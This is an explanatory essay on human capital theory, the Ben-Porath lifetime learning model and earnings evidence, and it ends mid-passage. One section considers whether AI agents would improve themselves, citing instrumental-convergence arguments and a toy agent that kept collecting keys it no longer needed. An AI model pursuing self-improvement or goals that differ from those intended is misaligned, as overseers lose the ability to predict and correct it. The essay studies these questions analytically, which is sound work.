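# Why Investment in Skills Falls as Time Runs Out, and Whether AI Agents Would Do the Same

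## Human capital, time horizons and the question about AI

Human capital is the skills and knowledge that raise what a person can produce or earn. Economists call it capital because, like a machine, it requires an investment up front and then yields a return over many years. People build most of it early in life, partly, economists argue, because the young have more years to benefit from a new skill. Many AI safety researchers expect capable AI agents to try to improve their own abilities, whatever their goals. If the value of an improvement depends on the time left to use it, that may be true of only some agents.

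The economist Gary Becker won the Nobel Prize in 1992 and did much to establish the idea of human capital. In *The Age of Human Capital*, he uses the term to cover information, ideas and health as well as knowledge and skills. Knowledge and skills are the part that people acquire by learning, and they have the closest counterpart in a machine.

### What learning costs and what it returns

Becker (1962), in *Investment in Human Capital*, divides the cost of learning into direct costs, such as tuition, books and extra travel, and the earnings a person gives up while studying. He writes a student's net earnings as W = MP₀ − C, where MP₀ is what the student could have earned by working full time and C is the sum of the two costs. For example, a student who could earn 30,000 a year full time, but instead earns 8,000 from part-time work and pays 6,000 in fees, gives up 22,000 in earnings. The total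 cost is 28,000, which leaves net earnings of 2,000 for the year.

Forgone pay is easy to overlook and is often the larger part of the cost. In an Econlib encyclopedia entry, Becker put it at three-fourths of the private cost of an American college education. This is why enrolment could rise while fees climbed. Tuition rose about 67 percent in real terms over two decades, but forgone income barely changed, so the total cost to the average student rose only about 20 percent. These figures cover the 1980s and 1990s, and the split will differ where fees are much higher or lower.

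The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reports that adults with a tertiary qualification earn 54 percent more on average than those who stopped at upper secondary school. It puts the average lifetime gain, after costs, at more than 300,000 US dollars. Some of the earnings gap reflects differences between people who go to university and those who don't, but according to Becker's entry, a large gain remains after researchers adjust for test scores and family background.

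Becker applied the same accounting to learning at work. He counted a job that pays less at first and more later as involving an investment, even if the worker picks up the skill automatically, without time set aside for training. Critics of an early draft objected that such a worker is not trying to improve. Becker replied that two jobs with the same stream of earnings must involve the same investment, however the learning happens. His position is consistent, but it means we can't tell from a rising wage whether anyone decided to learn.

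### The horizon effect

Suppose a course costs 5,000 in fees and lost pay, and raises a worker's earnings by 1,000 a year for as long as she works. With 20 years left, she earns an extra 20,000, for a net gain of 15,000. With three years left, she earns an extra 3,000, for a net loss of 2,000. The payback point is five years, when the extra earnings equal the cost. The course is financially worthwhile only for workers with more than five years left, even if those with less time would learn equally well and pay the same price.

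The years in this example are the worker's remaining horizon, which is the time, or number of uses, left in which an investment can bring returns that the investor cares about. The horizon effect is the change in investment caused by a change in that horizon, with costs and ability held fixed. A skill may keep benefiting a firm or a family after the worker retires, but those benefits lengthen her horizon only if she cares about them.

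Discounting and depreciation both push the payback point further out. Most people value a gain next year less than an equal gain today, because they are impatient, could earn interest on money they have now, or might never receive the later gain. The discount rate is how fast this value falls with delay. At 5 percent a year, 1,000 received a year from now counts as about 952 today, and 1,000 received in 20 years as about 377. Depreciation is the rate at which the skill itself loses value, because people forget it or the work changes. If a programmer learns a language that employers are abandoning, her yearly gain from it will shrink however patient she is.

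For the same course, with gains arriving at the end of each year, the arithmetic runs as follows.

| Assumption | Gains over 3 years | Gains over 20 years | Years needed to recover 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting or depreciation | 3,000 | 20,000 | 5 |
| Discount rate of 5% | 2,723 | 12,462 | 6 |
| Depreciation of 10% a year | 2,710 | 8,784 | 7 |
| Both | 2,468 | 6,361 | 9 |

If the discount rate is high enough, no career is long enough for training to pay off. At a rate of 20 percent, receiving 1,000 a year forever is worth only 5,000 today. Any worker who will one day retire gets less than that, and so loses money on the course. A very impatient investor with decades ahead can therefore turn down training, much as a patient investor who is about to stop working would.

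The horizon also matters far more at the end of a career than at the start. Becker calculated that the return on an American college education would rise only slightly if graduates could work forever, and he thought the limit on working life had more effect on investments made after about age forty. In the example, at a discount rate of 5 percent, a fourth year of use adds 823 to the value of the course, while a forty-first adds 135. The horizon effect among twenty-year-olds is therefore likely to be small, unless the event under study greatly changes their prospects. Ben-Porath's *The Production of Human Capital and the Life Cycle of Earnings* (1967) turned this reasoning into a formal model of a whole working life.

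### Other reasons why learning may fall with age

Older people train less, as the horizon effect predicts, but other explanations predict the same thing. Becker listed several: the young may be keener to learn, quicker to absorb new ideas, freer of family duties, more easily supported by parents, or more willing to change their routines. He argued that the young would have a greater incentive to invest even if age changed none of these things. His argument concerns incentives and leaves open how much of the observed decline the horizon explains. Four other explanations matter most, and each can make the 5,000 course not worth taking for an older worker, even if the time left to work stays the same.

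- Learning may become slower. If a worker needs twice as many hours to master the same material, the course costs more, and she may retain less of it.
- The pay given up may be higher. Say the 5,000 consists of 1,000 in fees and 4,000 in lost earnings. For a colleague on double the wage the cost is 9,000, and the payback point moves from five years to nine, unless the course also adds more to the higher wage.
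- The worker may already have the skill, or most of it. If the course adds only 400 a year to what she can earn, she needs more than twelve years to recover the cost.
- The employer may decide. Much training happens only if a firm offers it, and a firm may pass over older staff because of what its managers believe about them.

An employer's decision about training is hard to classify because the firm has its own time horizon. Becker showed that firms gain more from training their workers the longer the labour contract lasts. The firm's horizon therefore depends on how long the worker will stay, which may differ from how long her career will last. A 25-year-old who will leave in two years is a worse prospect for the firm than a 55-year-old who will stay for ten. A manager who refuses to train a 63-year-old may be responding to a short horizon or to prejudice, and an observer cannot tell which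 from the refusal alone.

Becker proposed a test that could separate his explanation from the others. If a skill raises earnings for only two years before it goes out of date, a worker of 30 and a worker of 55 both get the full gain, and only people about to retire have less reason to invest. If the skill lasts for decades, the 30-year-old gains much more. So if the horizon explanation is right, the gap in investment between young and old should be wide for durable skills and narrow for short-lived ones. Slower learning or heavier family duties would not obviously produce this pattern.

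Another approach is to compare people of the same age who have different horizons. Becker's examples include conscripts, who have less reason than professional soldiers to master purely military skills, and temporary migrants to a city, who have less reason than permanent residents to learn what pays there. Such groups usually differ in other ways too. In his Econlib entry, Becker describes American women moving into law, medicine and accounting as they began to spend more of their lives in paid work, which is what a longer horizon would produce. But he also notes that women had earlier avoided or been excluded from some well-paid fields, and falling barriers would have had the same result. Cleaner evidence comes from events that change people's horizons without changing their age, such as a law that raises the retirement age for people born after a certain date, or an experiment in which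 the researcher sets the number of rounds left.

### Would an AI agent invest in itself?

The case for expecting AI agents to improve themselves rests on the observation that better thinking helps with nearly everything, rather than on wages or careers. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that any system which pursues goals will tend to model how it works and make itself better. He called such tendencies drives because they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". In a workshop talk on the same paper, he applied the argument to almost every sufficiently powerful AI system. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the name instrumental convergence to the general idea that agents with very different final goals would share certain subgoals, because those subgoals raise the chance of success for many goals in many situations. One of his imagined machines counts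 grains of sand, another calculates digits of pi and a third makes paperclips. Each would choose its actions better if it reasoned better, so each has a reason to improve its own cognition.

Put that way, the argument includes the benefit of better cognition but omits the effort of acquiring it. Bostrom did allow that an agent might prefer less knowledge and less intelligence if acquiring more takes time and effort. The agent would then have to weigh that effort against the time left to benefit from it, as a worker does when deciding whether to train. The question is whether an agent with a short-term objective lacks the motive to improve itself.

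An agent trying to complete as much work as possible before a deadline might have to choose between starting at once and first spending an hour building a tool that doubles its speed. With ten hours left, building the tool gives it nine hours at double speed, equivalent to 18 hours of ordinary work instead of ten. If only 90 minutes remain, it gets half an hour at double speed, equivalent to one hour of ordinary work instead of an hour and a half. Building the tool increases the total work done only if more than two hours remain. Ten hours is a short time by human standards, but it is long enough to give this agent a clear reason to improve. If the tool took a minute to build, a few minutes would be long enough.

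A short objective removes the motive only for improvements whose benefits come after the period the objective covers. How many improvements that rules out depends on how much time and how many resources machines need to improve themselves, which the human evidence doesn't settle. Some of the rival explanations for the decline in human investment also apply to AI better than others. A computer program doesn't slow down with age, but it does give up current output while it works on itself, and it may already have the ability it would gain.

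### Three meanings of "horizon" in AI

Discussions of AI use the word "horizon" for at least three different quantities, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

The counterpart of a worker's remaining horizon is how far ahead an AI agent's objective reaches, meaning the span of future outcomes that affect the agent's choices. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) uses an agent called PlaNet as an illustration, and it is a simple case. PlaNet generates many possible sequences of actions over a fixed number of future steps, predicts what each would lead to, and adds up the reward it expects from each. A benefit that arrives after the last step adds nothing to the total. Researchers call an objective myopic if it gives no weight to outcomes beyond a short period or the current step.

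The length of a training episode, the period over which developers add up an AI system's reward, influences what the system learns to pursue but does not determine it. If developers train a system in one-hour episodes and reward it for each working program, it might learn to aim at finishing programs within the hour, or at there being as many working programs as possible, with no end date. Both aims could earn the same reward in training, but only the second would justify an improvement that takes a week to bring any benefit. Ngo and colleagues argue that advanced systems may well learn goals that extend beyond the situations they met in training. To show that a learned goal can differ from the intended one, they cite a toy environment in which an agent earned reward for opening boxes and needed a key for each. When keys became more plentiful than boxes, the agent kept collecting keys it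 could no longer use. The experiment concerned what the agent pursued, not how far ahead it looked, so it gives more support to the general claim that learned goals can differ from intended ones than to the specific claim that they can differ in time horizon.

The most widely quoted "time horizon" is a measure of ability from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, at which a model has a given chance of success, usually 50 percent. To estimate it, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve relating a model's success rate to the human time and finds where the curve crosses 50 percent. A two-hour horizon therefore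 refers to two hours of human work, which the model usually finishes several times faster.

The length of task that AI can complete has been rising quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reported that the best models now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. However, the time a task takes a person is only a rough measure of how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for the systems. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes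 to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Only the reach of the objective and the length of the episode affect an agent's motive to invest, and episode length does so by influencing how far the objective reaches. METR's measure, the length of task a model can complete, doesn't determine that reach. A model that can do a week of expert work may have an objective that ends with the current task, and a system that fails at anything longer than a minute could have a goal that extends for decades. A more capable agent may be able to build the same improvement in less time and so break even sooner, but this doesn't change its objective.

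## The Ben-Porath model of lifetime learning

The earlier example involved a single decision about whether to pay 5,000 for a course that would raise earnings by 1,000 a year. Over a career, people face such decisions continually and also choose how much to learn each time. Ben-Porath modelled the whole sequence as a person dividing her time between earning and building skills to maximise lifetime earnings. The solution gives how much she learns at each age. Other economists had already argued that the young learn more because they have longer to collect the return. Ben-Porath added the cost of producing skill, which determines how steeply learning falls as the end of a career approaches.

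### Earning and learning

The model treats skill as a single stock, K, rather like a number of identical machines. Each unit brings in a₀ a year on the labour market, so a person who spends all her time working earns

Y = a₀K

Ben-Porath called Y her earning capacity. To produce new skill, she uses some of the skill she already has, together with things she buys:

Q = β₀ (sK)^β₁ D^β₂

- Q is the amount of new skill she produces in a year.
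- s is the share of her time that she gives to learning, from 0 to 1.
- D is the quantity of purchased inputs, which Ben-Porath said could be "anything from tuition to vitamin pills".
- β₀ measures how productive she is as a learner.
- β₁ and β₂ measure how strongly Q responds to each input. If β₁ is 0.5, using 1 percent more of her own skill and time raises Q by about 0.5 percent.

Ben-Porath assumed that β₁ and β₂ add up to less than 1, so learning has diminishing returns. Learning twice as much in a year takes four times the inputs if the sum is 0.5, and about 2.4 times if it is 0.8.

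Her stock of skill grows by Q − δK a year, where δ is the rate of depreciation. Learning costs her the pay she gives up, a₀sK, plus her spending on purchased inputs. At each moment she chooses s and D to maximise her total future earnings minus these costs, discounted at the interest rate r, up to a known date T when she stops earning anything from her skill.

The model leaves out leisure, so an hour away from learning is always an hour of work. It also assumes that the person takes no pleasure in studying or in being skilled, knows T and all future wages and prices for certain, and can borrow as much as she likes at the rate r. Unlimited borrowing lets her maximise her earnings first and decide separately when to spend them. Without it, a poor student might leave school early because she needs money now, even with fifty years of work ahead.

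Ben-Porath applied the same objective from birth, when parents make the decisions. He noted that parents who counted only the years their child would live with them would invest less, and the child would start work sooner. These parents' investment horizon would be much shorter than the child's career.

### What one more unit of skill is worth

A unit of skill that the person gains at time t earns a₀ a year at first. After v years, depreciation leaves only a fraction e^(−δv) of it, and discounting multiplies the value of what it earns by e^(−rv). Its earnings v years from now therefore count today as a₀e^(−(r+δ)v). Adding these up from now until T gives the value of the unit:

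P(t) = [a₀ / (r + δ)] · [1 − e^(−(r+δ)(T−t))]

The first bracket is what the unit would be worth if she could use it forever. The second is the fraction of that value she can collect in the T − t years she has left. The interest rate and the depreciation rate enter only as a sum, so a skill that depreciates by 3 percent a year at an interest rate of 5 percent has the same value as a permanent skill at an interest rate of 8 percent.

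If r + δ is 0.08, a unit of human capital that earns 1,000 a year would be worth 12,500 to someone who never retired, about 9,980 to someone with 20 years left before retirement, and about 4,120 to someone with five.

### Why people spread learning over a career

A person who maximises earnings keeps learning until the last unit costs as much as it is worth. Write β for β₁ + β₂. When she uses the cheapest mix of time and purchased inputs, the cost of the last unit she produces in a year is

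MC = c · Q^((1−β)/β)

where c depends on prices and on her ability to learn. Because β is below 1, this marginal cost starts at zero and rises with the amount she learns in the year. Setting it equal to P(t) gives

Q = (P / c)^(β/(1−β))

K does not appear in this result because Ben-Porath assumed that greater skill raises the pay a person loses during an hour of learning and the productivity of that hour in exactly the same proportion, so the two effects cancel. Economists call this assumption the neutrality hypothesis. The model's implications for the horizon effect depend heavily on it.

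Rising marginal cost stops people from doing all their learning at once. Ben-Porath explained in *The Production of Human Capital over Time* (1970) that learning opportunities in any one period are limited, and each further unit of skill requires a larger sacrifice. A person who moves some learning to next year loses a year of its returns but learns more cheaply in both years. Beyond a certain amount of learning in one year, the saving from postponing more outweighs the loss.

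Without diminishing returns, people would either study full time or not study at all. García and Heckman (2023), in *Human Capital Accumulation and Earnings Dynamics over the Life Cycle*, work through a version in which full-time study raises skill by a constant percentage a year, however much the person already has. If that rate is 16% before depreciation and r + δ is 0.08, their formula implies that a person should study full time until about nine years before T, and then never again. With no end date, they would put off work forever. Ben-Porath rejected constant returns because they imply a period of zero pay followed by a jump to full earning capacity, which is not how most people's earnings develop.

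### From school to retirement

The solution has three phases. In the first, young people have little skill and a long time to use what they gain, so learning as much as they want can take up all their time. During this phase s equals 1 and they earn nothing. A new unit of skill is worth even more to them than P(t), because it also makes their remaining study more productive. Learning can increase from year to year in this phase because students have more skill to learn with and more reason to spend money on tuition.

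People who learn quickly study full time for longer. Those who start with more earning power stop sooner, as do those with a higher discount rate. Retiring later also lengthens full-time study, but by less than the years added before retirement. García and Heckman use one illustrative set of values with a discount rate of 5 percent, no depreciation and no purchased inputs. Under these values, someone with 60 years between starting to learn and retiring would study full time for 17 years. She would study for about 11 years if she had only 30, and about 19 if she never had to retire.

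The second phase begins when she has enough skill to produce all the new skill she wants without using all her time. She then divides her time between working and learning, and she learns less each year as P(t) falls. The third phase is only the date T itself, when a new unit of skill is worth nothing and she invests nothing. At every earlier date she learns at least a little, because the first small amount of learning in any year costs almost nothing.

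That last result conflicts with the example of the 5,000 course, which anyone with less than five years left should refuse. They differ because Ben-Porath assumed that people can buy learning in amounts as small as they like. Commenting on Ben-Porath's 1970 paper, the economist Lester Thurow objected that the main investments in a trade come in lumps. A person must learn most of what an electrician knows before she can work as one. When skills come in lumps, each has a payback point, and a worker may stop learning well before she retires.

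In the second phase, pay is an imperfect measure of skill, because it rises both when a worker gains skill and when she spends less of her time learning. Her pay therefore keeps rising for a while after depreciation has begun to reduce her stock of skill. Without depreciation, her pay would rise all the way to T.

### How late the horizon effect comes

The table uses r + δ = 0.08 and skill that earns 1,000 a year. The last two columns show how much a person learns in a year as a percentage of what she would learn with no end date.

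| Years left | Value of the skill | Learning if β₁ + β₂ = 0.5 | Learning if β₁ + β₂ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 11,990 | 96% | 85% |
| 20 | 9,976 | 80% | 41% |
| 10 | 6,883 | 55% | 9% |
| 5 | 4,121 | 33% | 1% |

The value of skill falls slowly early in a career and faster later. It falls by 17 percent between 40 and 20 years before the career ends, then by 59 percent over the next 15 years.

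Learning is proportional to the value of skill raised to the power β/(1−β). With ten years left, the value of skill is 55 percent of its level with no end date. If β is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and learning also falls to 55 percent. If β is 0.8, the exponent is 4 and learning falls to about 9 percent (0.55⁴). When returns diminish slowly, the marginal cost curve is nearly flat, so a modest drop in the value of skill makes most of the learning no longer worthwhile. The time and money spent on learning fall faster still, because people first give up the units of learning that take the most time and money. With ten years left, this spending falls to 30 percent of its level with no end date if β is 0.5, and to 5 percent if β is 0.8.

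By the same formula, retiring two years later raises the value of skill by less than 1 percent for a person with 40 years of work left, 12 percent for a person with ten, and 30 percent for a person with five. If the sum is 0.8, the person with five years left would nearly triple her learning, though from a very low level.

A higher discount rate delays the horizon effect further. If r + δ is 0.15 instead of 0.08, skill is worth much less at every age, but with 20 years left it still has 95 percent of the value it would have with no end date. Jacob Mincer, another economist who commented on the 1970 paper, criticized Ben-Porath's model because only the finite length of life could make investment decline in it, and discounting makes the distant end of a career almost irrelevant to a young worker. If discount rates are high, it is therefore hard to explain with the model why investment falls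 steeply among people in their thirties.

The value of β₁ + β₂ remains uncertain. Gao, Keane and colleagues (2026) found in *The Human Capital Production Function* that many combinations of the model's parameter values fit earnings data almost equally well.

### With no end date

Ben-Porath wrote of the second phase, "If the horizon were infinite, the demand curve would not slide down". The demand curve is P(t), the value of one more unit of skill. Without T, it would stay at a₀/(r + δ) forever, and the person would produce the same amount of new skill every year. García and Heckman show that her pay would then rise in a straight line if there were no depreciation. So in the basic model, the approach of T accounts for the entire decline in the amount people learn after full-time study ends.

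The result applies to the amount of skill produced, not the hours spent learning. As a person becomes more skilled, she needs less time to produce the same amount of new skill. In García and Heckman's example with no end date, a discount rate of 5 percent and an exponent of 0.5, the share of time spent learning falls to half ten years after full-time study ends, and to a third after 20 years. If skill also depreciated by 3 percent a year, the share would settle at about 19 percent, just enough to replace the skill she loses. Hours of training recorded in a survey could therefore fall with age even among people who never expected to retire.

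The discount rate still affects how much a person learns when her life has no end date. If she discounts the future heavily, she may learn little every year, but she has no reason to learn less next year than this year.

### If skill makes learning more or less expensive

All of this depends on the neutrality hypothesis. If experience improves people's work faster than their ability to learn, the pay lost to an hour of study rises faster over a career than the skill it produces, and investment would decline even with no end date. Ben-Porath pointed out that this effect could matter more than the horizon when people are young, because P(t) barely changes then. If skill instead helps more with learning than with work, investment can rise for a time after full-time study before the approaching end date reduces it.

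In 1970 Ben-Porath himself tentatively rejected neutrality after comparing its implications with estimates of training costs. He suggested that people choose different kinds of skill at different ages. Some skills, such as those taught in school, mainly make later learning easier, so they are most valuable to someone with much still to learn. Later, when less learning lies ahead, people have more reason to choose skills they can use directly at work. If so, a short horizon would change what people learn as well as how much.

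Using German and American data, Ma, Nakab and Vidart (2026) found in *How do Workers Learn?* that learning from coworkers decreases with experience, while on-the-job training first increases and then decreases. A shrinking horizon can't explain the increase. It could come from skills that make further training more productive, or from a shift between the two kinds of learning. A model with one stock of skill and one way to add to it can't distinguish these two explanations.

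### When people choose how much and how long to work

Ben-Porath took hours of work and the date T as given. When people value leisure, the highest income is not always the best outcome. Blinder and Weiss (1976), in *Human Capital and Labor Supply*, therefore modelled a person who maximises satisfaction from income and free time together.

Heckman (1976), in *Estimates of a Human Capital Production Function Embedded in a Life-Cycle Model*, showed that the value of a skill depends on the discounted number of hours a person will work, rather than the number of years. With r + δ at 0.08, someone who will work half time for 20 years gets about as much from a new skill as someone who will work full time for between six and seven years. The remaining horizon is therefore better measured by expected use than by calendar time, and it need not shrink every year. For example, if a parent of small children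 expects to return to full-time work, most of her working hours may still be some years away, and the value of learning can rise as they approach.

Retirement is the largest of these choices. Manuelli, Seshadri and Shin (2012), in *Lifetime Labor Supply and Human Capital Investment*, kept Ben-Porath's account of how people produce skill but let them decide when to stop working. The formula for the value of skill stays the same, except that the chosen retirement age replaces T. A worker retires when the extra income from working longer no longer makes up for the leisure she would give up. Skill raises that income, so a more skilled worker has a reason to retire later. Retiring later in turn makes skill more valuable, so investing in skill and delaying retirement reinforce each other.

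A tax increase shows how this feedback works. Even if the retirement age is fixed, a higher tax on earnings discourages learning when people can't fully deduct what they spend on it. If people can choose when to retire, having less skill and a lower take-home wage also leads them to retire earlier, provided the government returns the revenue in a way that leaves them no poorer. The shorter career then reduces learning further. In simulations, Manuelli and colleagues found that adopting American tax and retirement rules would raise output per worker in several European countries by 15 to 35 percent in the long run, mostly because people would acquire more skill. These estimates depend on the calibrated model's assumptions about how people learn.

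The feedback makes comparisons between workers hard to interpret. If employees who plan to work until 70 train more than those who plan to stop at 60, they may have trained because they expected to work longer. But they may also plan to work longer because the training raised their pay. This is another reason to study retirement laws rather than workers' own plans.

People can also invest in extending T. Ben-Porath noted that some investments affect the date of death, and Mincer suggested that much of people's investment in themselves late in life serves to prolong their productive years. Health care that extends a 60-year-old surgeon's career gives her more time to use her existing skill and can make new training worthwhile.

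### When the end date is uncertain

People don't know when they will die, or when illness or redundancy will end their careers. Kalemli-Ozcan, Ryder and Weil, in *Mortality Decline, Human Capital Investment, and Economic Growth*, studied the simplest kind of uncertainty, in which a person faces the same probability of death, ρ, in every year of life. The chance of still being alive after v years is then e^(−ρv). Multiplying future earnings by this chance has exactly the same effect as adding ρ to the interest rate. With depreciation included, a unit of skill is worth

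a₀ / (r + δ + ρ)

at every age. This kind of risk reduces learning but does not make it decline over time, because a survivor always has the same life expectancy, 1/ρ, however long she has lived.

In a simple example, a unit of skill earns each of two people 1,000 a year, and r + δ is 0.08. One will certainly stop working in ten years. The other has a 10 percent risk of having to stop each year, so she also has ten years left on average. The skill is worth about 6,880 to the first and 5,560 to the second. Nine years later, if both are still working, it is worth only 960 to the first, who has a year left, but still 5,560 to the second. Predicting how investment will change therefore requires knowing whether the end gets closer as time passes, as well as the average time left.

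In Kalemli-Ozcan and colleagues' model, people leave school when another year would raise their wage by a proportion equal to r + ρ, the interest rate plus the constant yearly risk of death. In the version with an exact solution, years of schooling equal 1/(r + ρ). At an interest rate of 5 percent, someone with a life expectancy of 50 years would study for about 14 years, and someone with a life expectancy of 80 would study for 16. Kalemli-Ozcan and colleagues acknowledge that a constant risk of death is unrealistic. Human mortality rises with age, so people face both a risk of death that works like discounting and an approaching end to their careers. Researchers dispute whether longer lives have in fact led to more schooling.

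### When people learn by working

In Ben-Porath's model, a person learns only by giving up time at work. But much skill comes from the work itself, and Ben-Porath admitted that joint production of pay and skill was "too prevalent to be excluded". He suggested thinking of s as a choice between jobs, some that pay more now and others that teach more. A worker with a short horizon would then prefer a job that pays more now. But if every job offered the same mix of pay and learning, she could not give up one for more of the other by changing jobs.

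In a pure model of learning by doing, a shorter horizon reduces the reward for working rather than the time people set aside to train. Heckman noted that if work raises future wages, an hour of leisure costs the current wage plus the future earnings that an hour of work would have brought. Suppose an hour of work pays 20 now and adds skill worth 1 a year. With r + δ at 0.08, the hour is worth about 32 with 40 years left and about 24 with five years left. An older worker therefore has somewhat less reason to work extra hours, but she still learns whenever she works.

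The two models therefore predict different responses when the government postpones retirement. In Ben-Porath's model, a 58-year-old who must work two years longer should start training more immediately. With pure learning by doing, her skill at 60 will be higher only if she works more hours in the meantime. Manuelli and colleagues observe that such models tie skill directly to decisions about how much to work.

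The two models also predict different patterns of earnings. Blandin (2018), in *Learning by Doing and Ben-Porath*, showed that in Ben-Porath's model, differences in pay growth between workers should disappear late in life because everyone stops investing. The learning-by-doing model can't reproduce this. If real workers learn in both ways, a study that measures only formal training will miss part of their investment, and that part may respond little to the time they have left.

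### When people value skill for itself

A person may want to speak Italian or play the piano whether or not anyone pays her for it. The horizon for such a skill is the rest of her life, or as long as she can enjoy it. Suppose that the unit of skill that earns 1,000 a year also gives her enjoyment worth 200 a year, and that she will live for 20 years after retiring. On the day she retires, a new unit is still worth about 2,000 to her, whereas in the basic model it would be worth nothing. She should still learn less as she gets older, but she has no reason to stop when she retires.

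Practical skills can also make leisure more productive. Heckman considered the case in which skill raises the productivity of work and leisure in the same proportion. The value of skill then depends on all the time a person has left, however she divides it between the two. A change in life expectancy would therefore affect the value of learning, but a change in the retirement age would not.

Thurow thought economists could not treat these cases as minor exceptions. A machine's owner can leave it in a factory, but a worker has to be present wherever her skills are used, so she cares what the work is like. He remarked that probably nobody at the conference where he spoke had chosen the occupation that would earn them the most. He added that learning can change what people want, as a music appreciation course is meant to, which makes it hard to say in advance what the skill will be worth to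 them.

Enjoying the process of learning is different from valuing the result. A person enjoys a class while she is taking it, so the enjoyment helps offset the fees and lost time immediately, however many years she has left. If the enjoyment is worth more than the fees and lost time, she has a reason to attend even if she will never use what she learns.

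## What lifetime earnings show about investment in skills

Employers record pay but seldom record how much people learn, so economists who want to test Ben-Porath's model on whole careers infer investment from pay. They look at how wages rise, flatten and sometimes fall with age, and work out what pattern of investment would have produced that curve. The result depends on what they assume about the return to learning, and on whether anything else makes wages rise.

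### From pay to investment

A worker who could earn 40,000 this year but gives up 8,000 of it to learn is paid 32,000. If learning returns 10 percent a year, she could earn 40,800 next year, and if she then gives up only 7,000, her pay rises to 33,800. Of the 1,800 increase, 800 is the return on what she learned and 1,000 comes from spending less on learning. Her pay has grown by 5.6 percent, although her earning capacity has grown by only 2 percent.

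While people invest in skills, their observed earnings understate their earning capacity, and the gap is largest at the ages when they invest most. Mincer (1974), in *Individual Acquisition of Earning Power*, used this relationship to infer investment from the shape of the earnings curve. If people invested the same amount each year and their skills didn't depreciate, their pay would rise in a straight line. Under these assumptions, pay that flattens with age implies that investment is shrinking. A worker who invests also starts out earning less than an equally schooled colleague who doesn't, but catches up in less than ten years if the return is above 10 percent.

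Calculating how much money workers invest from the earnings curve requires a further assumption about how investment declines. Mincer later assumed that the share of earning capacity a worker invests falls in a straight line to zero. On that assumption, American men in 1976 were estimated to invest 32 percent of their earning capacity when they started work and nothing 26 years later, with a return of 12 percent. A new worker's wage would then be 68 percent of what he could earn.

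### How much wage growth comes from learning

Two decades later, *The Production of Human Capital and the Lifecycle of Earnings* (Mincer, 1994) compared investment inferred from wages with investment that workers reported. The wage curve implied that American workers had invested about $88 billion in 1976. Mincer took off 15 percent for the cost of searching for jobs, leaving $75 billion. He then took the time that workers in a survey from the same year said they spent learning on the job and valued it at their wages, which gave a total of $56 billion. He concluded that learning accounts for roughly 75 percent of wage growth within firms, with a plausible range of 65 to 85 percent.

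In Mincer's reading of earlier studies, moves between firms account for less than 20 percent of wage growth over a career. Together, the two figures imply that learning on the job accounts for about 60 percent of career wage growth, or slightly more.

The estimate is indirect, because the ratio of the two costs equals learning's share of wage growth only if the hours people reported earned the return Mincer assumed. He also counted as training a third of the hours in which people learned and produced at the same time. If some of that learning was a by-product of ordinary work, workers may have given up no pay for it. The 75 percent is therefore better evidence that learning raises wages than that people deliberately invest in learning.

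### When earning capacity peaks

In Ben-Porath's model, earning capacity also peaks before pay does, because pay keeps rising for a while as workers spend less of their time learning. Under Mincer's straight-line assumption, the gap between the two peaks is about one divided by the rate of return, or roughly eight years at 12 percent.

Nobody can observe capacity directly, so Mincer used hours of work to estimate when it peaks. A worker who takes an hour off gives up what she could have earned or learned in it, which is her full capacity wage. If people work most when their time is worth most, hours should peak when capacity does. Using annual American surveys from 1964 to 1991, he followed six cohorts of men, each divided into four education groups. Hours peaked before wages in 22 of the 24 groups. Within each education level, wages peaked an average of six to nine years after hours, close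 to the prediction, although the lag ranged from minus one year to 20 across the 24 groups.

Learning by doing would produce the same lag. A worker who takes an hour off would also lose the future earnings from what they would have learned. Because that loss shrinks as retirement approaches, the full value of an hour peaks before the wage does. Gary Becker and a co-author had instead explained the lag by interest and impatience, which lead people to do more of their work early in life. Mincer replied that their account doesn't predict how long the lag should be. His test supports the idea that the wage leaves out part of the value of working time, but it can't establish whether that part is deliberate training.

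### Comparing ages and following cohorts

The age at which wages peak also depends on the economy. Mincer calculated that if general wage growth slowed by one percentage point a year, wages would peak almost seven years earlier, even if people invested in skills in the same way over their lives. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing workers of different ages in a single year, but those workers also had different schooling and opportunities.

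The choice makes a large difference. *The College Premium Rollercoaster and the Rebound of Lifetime Wage Growth* (Fonseca, Lalé and colleagues, 2025) calculates wage growth both ways from American census data on men working full time. In 1940, college-educated men with 30 to 39 years of experience earned 63 percent more than those with under ten. But the men who entered work around 1940 were earning more than three times their starting wage 30 years later. Wages rose by only 69 percent over 30 years for those who entered in 1970, and by 96 percent for those who entered in 1990.

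Pay can rise because workers have more skill or because employers pay more for each unit of skill, and pay records alone don't show which happened. Fonseca and colleagues tried to separate the two by estimating a version of Ben-Porath's model in which skill prices, starting skills and learning ability could all change over time. They concluded that the price of college-educated labour relative to other labour had stayed very stable since 1940, and that recent cohorts had started work with less skill and learned less readily. They relied on the model to work out how much of the curve in each cohort's wages came from learning. If employers changed how they reward experience for some other reason, that could appear in the estimates as a change in the workers.

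### Testing neutrality

Researchers can attribute all of a fall in investment to the shrinking time left to benefit from it only if skill raises pay and the productivity of learning in the same proportion, an assumption called neutrality. If skill raises pay by more, people cut back on learning even without an approaching end date. Ben-Porath tentatively rejected neutrality in 1970 after finding that investment fell faster over working life than the shrinking payoff period could explain.

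Heckman ran a more demanding test, using 1970 US census data on employed white men who had attended college but done no postgraduate study. He averaged wages and hours at each age from 23 to 65 and treated the averages as one man's career. He then looked for the pattern of learning time that best met two conditions. Each year's wage had to follow from earlier learning, and an hour's pay had to equal the present value of what an hour of learning would add to later earnings. He set the interest rate at 10 percent.

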